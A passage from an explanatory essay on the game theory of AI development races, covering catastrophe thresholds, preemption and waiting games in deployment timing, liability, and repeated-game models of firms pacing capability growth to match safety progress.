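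In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) frame the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then dispute that racing is in a player's interest. They argue that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The effect on opponents can't arise in a game where both sides choose once and simultaneously, so this part of their argument needs a model in which players respond to each other.

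### How likely must catastrophe be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, includes the chance of catastrophe in the payoffs. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side wins and keeps control of its system, it gains W and the other side loses W. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose D.

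If its rival pauses, a side that builds expects (1 − *q*)W − *q*D. This is negative, and so worse than pausing, when

*q* > W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of catastrophe is below a crossover level, and a stag hunt when it is above. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the crossover is at 10 per cent. The essay is responding to a claim that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. In this model, a crossover of 50 per cent would mean that catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more. By their own estimates, then, a mutual pause could be an equilibrium.

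The crossover doesn't depend on the penalty for losing, because it depends only on the payoffs from building and pausing when the rival pauses. But the penalty does affect how confident a developer must be that its rival will pause. With W = 1, D = 9, *q* = 20 per cent and a penalty of 1 for losing, pausing is the better choice if the rival is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. If the penalty rises to 3, the required probability rises to 62 per cent. The game is still a stag hunt, but building is now risk-dominant.

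The model also assumes that neither side loses anything by pausing. One commenter on the essay objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to extend human life may see delay as a threat to their own survival, and a company that must repay its investors would also lose by waiting. If a mutual pause lowered each side's payoff by 0.5 in the same example, the crossover would rise from 10 to 15 per cent.

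The essay assumes that the first superintelligence prevents or defeats any later one, so a second builder adds no danger, as in RAND's model. Its author notes in the comments that if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, pausing would be the only equilibrium once the risk was high enough.

### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. Their states choose between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing for maximum safety. A contest function turns capability and speed into chances of winning. If both states make the same choice, a leader that is ahead by Δ wins with probability

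1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ is technological uncertainty. Racing against a pausing rival is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability. Between equal states with σ = 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W now stands for the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at W = 1 and as much as the winner at W = 0. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. The table applies the thresholds derived by Roussel and colleagues to two equally capable states.

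| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | C at which a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium | C at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds, because developers then gain less by racing.

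A gap in capability can produce a different outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. With W = 1, σ = 0.1, C = 2 and a lead of 0.2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which makes the risk worth taking. The leader still does better by pausing, even when the laggard races.

Much of the case for a moratorium depends on what "pause" means. In the model, someone always builds superintelligence, even if both states pause, so a mutual pause is a race run at full safety. Two equal states each expect 0.5 from it when W = 1. A true moratorium would produce no winner. If it were worth only 0.25 to each state, and a state that broke it were certain to win, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 4. Self-interest could still support a moratorium, but only among states that fear catastrophe more.

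Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. These show growing concern, but none of them measures that cost against the value of winning. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its players race toward AGI even when they expect a loss from doing so, because leading is better than following. The paper expresses doubt that voluntary pause agreements would help, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection is decisive in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt an agreement can work by making each side more confident that the other will pause. A player that expects a loss from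 leading has no reason to lead if it is sure its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that a treaty would be valuable enough for states to risk revealing some secrets to verify it.

Confidence is harder to establish when developers disagree about the danger. Suppose one of the three developers in the example with the bonus doesn't believe that unanimous care is worth the extra 2. It will be fast whatever the others do. The other two can then never collect the bonus, so they do better by being fast as well, and all-fast is the only equilibrium even though two of the three take the danger seriously. Even if the third developer isn't a sceptic, the other two will be fast if they think it more likely than not that it is one.

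## When does competition make developers deploy too early, and when too late?

Testing takes time, so a careful developer usually deploys later. Competition gives it a reason to deploy earlier, because a rival that goes first may take customers who are hard to win back. But there is also a reason to wait, because the developer can learn from the rival's deployment whether similar systems are safe.

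### Undercutting a rival's date

In a preemption game, the first player to act gains an advantage, so each wants to act just before the other. Suppose two developers are building similar systems. The first to deploy gets a payoff of *t* if it deploys in month *t*, up to a maximum of 12, because its system keeps improving until month 12. The other gets 4. If both deploy at the same moment, each has an even chance of getting the first-mover's payoff.

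If both developers plan to wait until month 12, each expects 8, the average of 12 and 4. One of them could get almost 12 by deploying a day earlier. Its rival would then get only 4, so the rival would do better to deploy a day earlier still. Deploying earlier than the rival no longer helps at month 4, when going first and going second both yield 4. Each developer ends up with 4 instead of 8, and users get a system that has had eight months less work.

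Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole helped lay the groundwork for this analysis in 1985. According to the summary of the early literature in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, competition brings entry forward until the leader and the follower get the same payoff. The follower's payoff therefore determines the date. If it were 10 instead of 4, the developers would deploy in month 10 instead of month 4. A danger that both share does not change the date here. If accidents from deploying in month 4 reduce each developer's expected payoff by 6, both get −2, but leading and following still give the same payoff.

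*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, also models release as a preemption game. In the model, quality improves with development time, and firms don't bear all the harm from an unsafe release. In equilibrium, they release earlier than would be best for society.

### Waiting for a rival's accident

In a waiting game, the player that acts second learns from the one that acts first. Suppose two developers have built nearly identical systems, and it is equally likely that both are safe or both are flawed. A developer that deploys without knowing whether its system is safe gets 10 if it is safe and −8 if it is flawed, for an expected payoff of 1. A developer that lets its rival go first deploys only if the rival's system proves safe. It gets 8 if it deploys, because it has fewer customers, and 0 if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 4. Each developer would therefore rather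 follow than lead, although leading is better than never deploying.

It is an equilibrium for either developer to deploy at once while the other follows. But if nothing settles who goes first, both may hold back. Suppose that each month of delay lowers all payoffs by 10 per cent, and that a developer deploying now expects 1 even if its rival does the same. In the equilibrium in which both behave alike, each deploys in any month with a probability *p* that makes waiting worth exactly as much as deploying:

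4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 1.

This gives a *p* of about 3 per cent, and on average about 15 months pass before either developer deploys. Their expected payoffs total 2, compared with 5 if one of them had deployed immediately.

Uncertainty can cause delay even when developers learn nothing from their rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2002 finding by the economist Helen Weeds that rivals may both postpone an irreversible investment when the technology is risky and volatile enough. She compared them to marathon runners who keep pace with one another before anyone sprints.

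Whether developers race or wait depends on how much business a follower loses compared with what it learns. In the example, a follower with a safe system earns 8. If it earned less than 2, each developer would rather lead.

### Why similar systems encourage early deployment

Choi and colleagues' two-period model includes both forces. Each of two firms has a system that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays *L* in liability for an unsafe one. Firms that deploy in the same period split the market and the resulting profit or liability.

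A firm that deploys in the first period withdraws its system if the system proves unsafe. A firm that waits runs a beta test, which detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. It also sees how its rival's system performed. If that system was safe, the rival keeps a share *k* > 1/2 of the market and the firm that waited gets the rest. The correlation ρ measures how similar the two systems' risks are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).

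Choi and colleagues compare the equilibrium with the choices that would maximise the firms' joint profit. This separates the effect of competition from the effect of harm to outsiders, which even a monopolist might neglect. They define a race to the bottom as a case in which both firms deploy in the first period although their joint profit would be highest if neither did.

Suppose that the beta test is perfect, λ is 55 per cent, *k* is 80 per cent, *L* is 1 and both periods count equally. Deploying in the first period loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55). The firms would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the test, so their joint payoff would be highest if they waited. The table shows each firm's payoff, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas and multiplied by 100.

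| Risks of the two systems | Both wait | Deploying while the rival waits | Waiting while the rival deploys | Both deploy | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 29.9 | Both wait; both deploy |
| Identical | 22.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 | Both deploy |

The firms are in a stag hunt if their risks are independent and in a prisoner's dilemma if their risks are identical. In the stag hunt, Choi and colleagues describe early deployment by both firms as a race driven by "fear of missing out".

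Similarity has this effect because being first matters only if both systems are safe. If just one is safe, its owner gets the whole market regardless of who deployed first. Both are safe 20 per cent of the time if the risks are independent and 45 per cent of the time if they are identical. The expected gain from going first is therefore 6.1 with independent risks and 13.5 with identical ones. The first-period loss is 10 for a firm that deploys alone and 5 for each firm if both deploy. With independent risks, the gain exceeds the loss only if both firms deploy, but with identical risks it exceeds the loss even for a firm that deploys alone.

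Choi and colleagues consider this situation realistic because many AI products now build on a few foundation models. Their case for a large first-mover advantage is less certain. They cite user data, switching costs, and the use of a firm's own models to build the next ones. But they also note an argument by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright that the data advantage may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if learning soon levels off.

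### When firms wait for each other's results

Imperfect tests make a rival's deployment more informative. Suppose the two systems have identical risks, the test catches 75 per cent of unsafe systems, λ is 60 per cent and the first firm keeps 55 per cent of the market. On the same scale as the table, each firm gets 10 if both deploy early and 6.9 if both wait. If only one deploys early, it gets 2 and the firm that waits gets 18.

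Waiting is now each firm's best choice whatever its rival does, so neither deploys early, although both would earn more if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the selfish choice is to wait and let the other firm pay for the experiment. One early deployment would bring a joint profit of 20, the same as two, because the firms would learn nothing from a second trial of an identical system.

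Firms can also wait too long when their systems have nothing in common. If the first-mover advantage is small, a firm may delay deployment, hoping that its rival's system will fail and leave it with the whole market.

"Too late" means too late to maximize the firms' joint profit. If consumers in the last example gain as much from a safe system as a monopolist earns from it, early deployment is also better for society as a whole as long as an accident costs less than about 2.4 times a safe system's profit per period. If accidents cost more, free-riding still lowers the firms' joint profit, but it protects the public by delaying deployment. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, society does best if neither firm deploys in the first period.

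The next results are for *L* = 1 and equally weighted periods, with the other conditions varied. The typical problem is a race to the bottom when λ is 50 per cent, but becomes too little early deployment as λ rises. Above about 73 per cent, neither firm deploys early, which also maximises their joint profit. When λ is below two thirds, a larger first-mover advantage can turn excessive waiting into a race.

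Better testing doesn't always stop firms from deploying too early. When tests are poor, deploying early may be the best way for firms to learn, so they would do it even if they coordinated. As tests improve, waiting becomes better for the firms as a group, but each firm may still gain by deploying first.

Choi and colleagues suggest higher liability for more dangerous systems, together with measures to reduce first-mover advantages and make systems less alike. For a monopolist, the right liability is less than the full harm, because the firm doesn't capture the full benefit. If consumers gain as much as the firm earns, liability should be half the harm. Choi and colleagues also recommend public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to weaken first movers. But this could make systems more alike if many firms then built on the same open model.

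### Deploying at an expected loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, deployment ends the game, so nobody can withdraw a system or learn from a rival's mistake. The leader pays *I* to deploy AGI. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

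- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected cost of catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better if *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is. But the leader expects a profit only if *V* also exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Players therefore deploy at an expected loss when

*I*/π < *V* < (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

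The paper calls this range the "suicide region". With *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *D* = 10, it runs from *V* = 1.25 to *V* = 3.75. At *V* = 2, the leader's expected payoff is −1.4 and the follower's is −2. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 6.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more deployments loss-making without bringing deployment forward.

Both players would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. If both expect the prize *V* to grow beyond 3.75, each knows that the other will eventually want to deploy for profit. Each then tries to deploy just before the other, which moves deployment earlier, to the point where *V* is 1.25. If both are sure that *V* will never reach 3.75, waiting is also an equilibrium. The paper doesn't examine this, because it compares leading with following at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to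 future research.

A planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only if *V* were above 6.25. The paper derives two ways to raise the players' threshold to that level:

- **Liability:** A leader whose system proves unsafe pays 2*D*, or 20. The paper concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe.
- **Prize sharing:** The follower receives 40 per cent of the prize.

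At *V* = 6.25, a leader subject to the liability still expects −2, the same as the follower, so it deploys at a loss. With prize sharing, both break even.

Beliefs about a rival's competence can further strengthen the incentive to deploy first. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. It then believes that going first lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 when *D* is 10. This offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the developer prefers leading to following at any positive *V*. The motive grows with the developer's fear of catastrophe, and both developers can have it, although at least one must then be wrong about whose system is safer.

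### When a laggard takes the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that choose when to deploy a technology and how powerful a version to deploy. Each state's knowledge grows at random through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, from the second level on, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, until a state reaches the third level and has mastered the technology. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is the enmity between the states and is less than 1. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1.

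A simplified case shows when a laggard will gamble. Suppose that it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability *d*, fails harmlessly and then loses with probability *f*, and otherwise wins. Its expected payoff is −*d* − *fe*, which is better than −*e* if

*d* < *e*(1 − *f*).

If half of all attempts fail harmlessly, the laggard accepts a disaster risk of up to 15 per cent when enmity *e* is 0.3, and up to 30 per cent when *e* is 0.6. If 90 per cent fail harmlessly, it accepts at most 6 per cent even when *e* is 0.6, because it has little chance of winning.

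The full model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* follows the same pattern. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. A capable and hostile laggard cuts corners while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

The inequality also shows how safer technology can lead to riskier conduct. With *e* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.5, a laggard does not deploy if doing so would carry a 16 per cent risk of disaster. If safety research cuts that risk to 14 per cent, the laggard deploys, and the risk it creates rises from zero to 14 per cent.

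Stafford and colleagues find similar jumps in a worked case with *e* = 0.3 and one state in the lead. If the most powerful versions carry a risk below about 17 per cent per attempt, both states always deploy them. Between 17 and 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent there is one in which the leader holds back too. Below 17 per cent, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk because the states are already deploying the most powerful versions. These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, and the states might end up in a more dangerous one.

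### What developers can see, undo and foresee

The undercutting argument assumes that developers see a deployment as soon as it happens. This is reasonable for a public launch but less so for a system that a company uses only internally. Stafford and colleagues' model makes the stronger assumption that states observe each other's knowledge in every period. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms see each other's deployments and the results, but not each other's beta tests.

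In the basic preemption game and in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, deployment is also final. Whether this makes developers more careful depends on who bears the harm from a mistake. Suppose the firms with identical risks in Choi and colleagues' model could not withdraw an unsafe system and had to pay for its harm in both periods. Each would then get −10 instead of 17.5 if both deployed early, and waiting would be the best choice whatever the rival did. Irreversibility restrains these firms because a firm that waits avoids the liability, but it would not restrain players who suffer the same catastrophe whether they lead or follow.

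Developers must also anticipate each other's best replies. In the first example, a developer that looked only one step ahead would deploy just before month 12. Reaching month 4 would take about 35 rounds of undercutting by a week each. Developers could reach it without looking that far ahead if they repeatedly announced earlier dates in response to each other. But if they can keep revising their plans, they can also slow down when a rival does, or threaten to speed up if it doesn't. A model in which each developer picks a single deployment date leaves out both responses.

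## Can the threat of future racing keep developers cautious now?

Developers that can respond to each other may plan to stay careful as long as the others do, and to race otherwise. Whether such a plan restrains anyone depends on how much developers care about the future and whether they would carry out the threat to race.

### Three developers who choose again and again

Suppose the three developers in the example face the same choice in every round, with no fixed last round, and everyone can see afterwards who was careful. Each developer values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If a developer would value a guaranteed payoff next round at 90 per cent of the same payoff today, but sees a one-third chance that the contest will end first, its δ is 0.9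 × 2/3 = 0.6.

Now suppose that all three follow a grim trigger. Each is careful until somebody is fast, and from then on is fast for ever. A developer that keeps to this plan gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks it gets 4 once and 0 in every later round. Keeping to the plan is therefore at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4,

which means that δ must be at least 0.25. A developer could discount the next round by as much as three quarters and still prefer to be careful.

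In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T, R and P, the lowest discount factor δ sufficient to sustain caution is (T − R)/(T − P). *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies this formula to repeated games between people and AI systems. A larger temptation payoff, T, raises the threshold. If the payoff to being the only fast developer were 20 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 0.85. If one developer's lead settled the whole contest, its rivals could not punish it, because there would be no later rounds.

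The punishment does not have to last forever. If the developers race for only one round after a breach and then forgive it, a developer that cheats gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so a δ of one third is enough. But the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that there must be no known last round. If everyone knows that round 10 is the last, all three will be fast in it regardless of what happened before. Being careful in round 9 then brings no reward, so they will be fast in that round too, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. A game that might end in any round is less of a problem, because that possibility only lowers δ.

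Repeating the game makes care possible but does not guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for every developer to be fast in every round. If δ is at least 0.5, there is also an equilibrium in which two developers are always careful and the third is always fast. Each careful developer gets 1 per round. If it switched to fast, it would get 2 once and then 0 in every later round.

### Empty threats and forgotten ones

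A threat deters only if others believe it. In the earlier game of chicken between two countries, a country whose rival accelerates gets 3 by holding back and 2 by accelerating too. Suppose one country moves first, and the second announces that it will accelerate whatever the first does. If the first believes this, it holds back, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the first accelerated anyway, the second would do better by holding back, so its threat is not credible.

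A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Its strategies must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. In the game of chicken, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that the first country accelerates and the second holds back. The grim trigger is also subgame-perfect because, after a breach, each developer expects the other two to be fast in every round, so its best response is to be fast too.

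A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players respond only to the present state. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines the state as the part of history that still affects what players can do and the payoffs they will get. In the repeated example, earlier choices affect neither, so a developer using a Markov strategy cannot punish a breach. Being careful would lower its payoff by 1 now and leave its later payoffs unchanged. All-careful can therefore be a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated example, but never a Markov perfect one.

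Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction to Markov strategies partly on the principle that "bygones are bygones". They also argue that these strategies are the simplest consistent with rational play, and that the restriction often reduces many equilibria to a few. It is less severe in an AI race than in the repeated example, because racing changes the state. A firm that has raced has a more capable system, and its rival can respond to the capability gap but not to how it arose.

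### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to pace the frontier, that is, to slow capability growth so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask under what conditions two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, which may grow with the frontier's distance above the threshold. Because the danger comes from existing systems,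 a pause above the threshold removes it only once the threshold has caught up with the frontier.

A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. Its own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers it at rate β. If both race, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β until a disaster. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

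Suppose that both firms start level at the threshold. If they pace, they move with it at speed *g* and never face any risk. If they race, their profits grow faster but a disaster may end them. For each unit of initial profit, the two courses are worth

- pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + *h*)

Here *h* is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give endless racing the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard. It is an average of the hazards along the race, weighted by how much each date contributes to the firms' expected discounted profit.

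### Racing only, pacing only, or either

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. Below this lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, because a firm that starts level can secure the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does. It will always be at the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced, and the worst its rival can do to it is race too.

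The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, applies to a leading firm that considers slowing down while its rival keeps racing. This firm gives up more growth than it would if both slowed down, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit at the full rate. If *h* is above the upper cutoff, avoiding the hazard is worth even this larger sacrifice, and racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are Markov perfect equilibria. The pacing strategies work as follows:

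- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- The leader slows or pauses until its rival draws level, sometimes after first racing a little further. If safety is too far behind, it races for ever.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up.

Nobody punishes anyone in this equilibrium. A firm that jumps ahead gains little, because its rival closes the gap.

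In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. If the firms start level, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.345, so both prefer to pace. If one firm is instead at the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and slows to the pace of safety, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the leader's payoff per unit of its initial profit. The other two rows use the same formulas with a lower and a higher constant hazard.

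| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, and both pace after catch-up | Leader slows, but both race after catch-up | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 | Pacing |

At 0.9, the leader benefits from slowing down only if the rival will pace once it has caught up. Against a rival that always races, the leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up with 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. The firms face the same problem as in a stag hunt. At 1.2, the leader should slow down even if its rival never will.

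The labels in the last column cover only two plans, racing regardless and the pacing strategies, so there may be other equilibria. At a hazard of 1.2, racing regardless is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. If two level firms plan to race whatever happens, neither can lower the danger by slowing down, because the other sets the frontier. Their plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium at any hazard. Subgame perfection also requires that a firm would stick to its plan if it were ahead, and a leader facing a hazard of 1.2 would abandon it.

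Pacing strategies do not guarantee a safe path from every starting point. In the worked case with a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other will wait for safety only if the frontier is less than about 0.06 above it. Firms that race together from the threshold reach that gap when their profits have grown by about 13 per cent. Beyond it, they would lose too much growth by waiting and be exposed to danger for too long, so they race for ever. Firms may therefore reject a call for pacing that they would have accepted slightly earlier.

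Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same α and β, only racing is an equilibrium if *g* is below 0.1, and only pacing if *g* is above 0.55. Faster safety progress can also make racing less dangerous, which is why the labs in Gan's model race harder in response. But it lets pacing firms grow faster too, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this effect is at least as strong as the reduction in danger. Racing can still be an equilibrium when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

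If the hazard rises during the race, more patient firms are also more likely to pace, since they give more weight to the dangerous later stages. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change either cutoff. In the repeated example, by contrast, caution depends on patience because all of the punishment comes in the future.

### What retaliation adds

The strategies considered so far depend only on capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also examine all subgame-perfect equilibria, in which a firm may respond to anything its rival has done. The threat of future racing does not make pacing possible at lower hazards, because a firm can still secure the racing value by racing, and no threat can make it follow a course worth less than that.

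Every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a level start at the threshold leads to permanent racing by both firms if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and *r* + *h* is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). Each firm can secure the racing value, so any equilibrium must give the two firms at least twice that value in total. Under these conditions, only joint racing produces that much profit. With α = 2 and β = 1, *r* + *h* must exceed 5. It is 3.3 in the table's first row, so the theorem does not apply there. Permanent pacing is still impossible in that row, but the theorem does not exclude more complicated patterns.

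In the second result, the firms use a grim trigger, so both pace until one stops and then both race forever. If the hazard can never exceed (1 − *g*)α, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when it is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing at every point along the pacing path. With the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as for the Markov strategies. The result also applies to many other profit functions.

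The threat to race is credible because the hazard has a ceiling. Suppose that after a breach, one firm holds its capability a small amount *x* below where racing would have taken it. It then loses a share α*x* of its profit. At best, it avoids the danger on a stretch *x* of the race, which takes *x*/(1 − *g*) units of time to cover. If the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α, the risk avoided is at most α*x*, so the firm does at least as well by continuing to race.

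The threat of racing therefore deters firms only in a middle range of hazards. With a constant hazard of 0.9, under the ceiling of 1.0, it keeps both firms pacing. At 0.3 it deters neither firm, because both prefer a race. At 1.2 a leader would not carry out the threat, but the firms can pace without it. Fudenberg and Koh's illustration uses a hazard that keeps rising with distance and so has no ceiling. Its payoffs at the threshold match those for the constant hazard of 0.9, but the grim trigger theorem does not cover it.

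Cooperation between the firms can also be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that if *r* plus a constant hazard is less than α, and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. Each firm keeps to its turn because breaking the arrangement would lead both to race permanently. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2, *r* = 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm, while their turn-taking arrangement is worth more than 5 to each. Such large gains depend on very patient firms and on profits that grow exponentially with capability. Still, two firms may use the threat of retaliation to sustain an arrangement that is riskier for the public than pacing.

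Fudenberg and Koh derive a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every equilibrium when *r* is above α and safety advances at more than half of full speed. A firm that pauses lets its rival wait for safety, and the rival has its own profits to protect. The pausing firm is therefore guaranteed a certain payoff, which Fudenberg and Koh use to raise the guarantee at earlier dates. No equilibrium can make disaster too likely, because the firms would then get less than they can guarantee themselves.

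### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

Subgame perfection rules out punishments that a single player would want to abandon, but not those that all the players would want to abandon together. After a breach in the repeated example, the grim trigger gives all three developers 0 in every later round, when they could have 3 by returning to care. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can talk after a breach are unlikely to go through with a punishment that hurts them all. If the developers expect a breach to be forgiven, they can gain 1 from it and lose nothing later, so the original threat no longer deters them.

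Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a point where every player would rather switch to a course that the same equilibrium prescribes in other circumstances. Grim trigger fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma. Punishment can still work if it hurts the offender and leaves the other player no worse off than before. Farrell and Maskin prove that two sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in this way.

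A game with two developers shows how the threat of future racing can keep both careful now. In each round, each developer gets 1 if both are careful and 0 if both are fast. If only one is careful, it gets −1 and its fast rival gets 2. A developer that breaks cooperation by being fast must be careful in the next round while the other is fast, after which both return to being careful. The punisher earns 2 in that round instead of 1, so it has no incentive to end the punishment early. If the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, the offender will accept the punishment to restore cooperation, and the threat of it is enough to deter the breach.

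Making the threat credible is harder with three developers, a case that Farrell and Maskin's theorem does not cover. If the offender is careful while the other two are fast, each punisher gets 2 instead of the usual 3, and all three would gain by forgiving. One solution is to let only one punisher be fast. That punisher gets 4 and will oppose forgiveness, but the third developer must stay careful and gets 1, even though it did not commit the breach.

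The objection is stronger for firms in an AI race because the punishment may also be fatal. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.9 and one firm ahead by 0.1 at the threshold, each firm gets 0.345 per unit of its own initial profit if both race forever. If they let the gap close and then pace, the leader gets 0.370 and the follower 0.469, so both would want to drop the punishment.

The Markov pacing strategies are less exposed to this objection. When one firm takes the lead, the other catches up, which benefits the firm catching up and adds no danger while it is behind. The strategies depend only on the current state, not on how it arose, so they include no special punishment for the firms to forgive. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model can therefore last without the grim trigger, whereas restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma needs either that or some other punishment.

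### Assumptions that matter for real developers

The model has two firms, and either one can match the other's pace. A third firm that always raced would eventually set the frontier, and restraint by the first two would then no longer reduce the danger. The model also has no point at which a firm wins outright. If a lead could become decisive, a firm might abandon restraint in the hope of winning before its rivals could respond.

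The model takes safety progress as given. The firms choose how fast to develop but not how much to spend on safety, so a pause gives safety research more time but no extra staff or computing power. If the firms had to pay for safety research themselves, each might leave the work to the other, since the threshold protects both.

The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, which biases it toward racing. In the worked case, with a constant hazard of 0.3, racing is worth more than pacing. If a firm also had to pay damages equal to two thirds of its value at the time of the disaster, the same hazard would lower its payoff as much as a hazard of 0.5 does without damages, and racing and pacing would be worth the same.

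Finally, both firms see each other's capabilities immediately, and no outside body enforces the pace. If progress became visible only after a delay, pacing would be harder to sustain, because a firm could build a lead before anyone responded. Outside penalties would make pacing easier to sustain, because firms would no longer have to rely on the threat of a race that would endanger them too.

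## What if developers cannot see how far along their rivals are?

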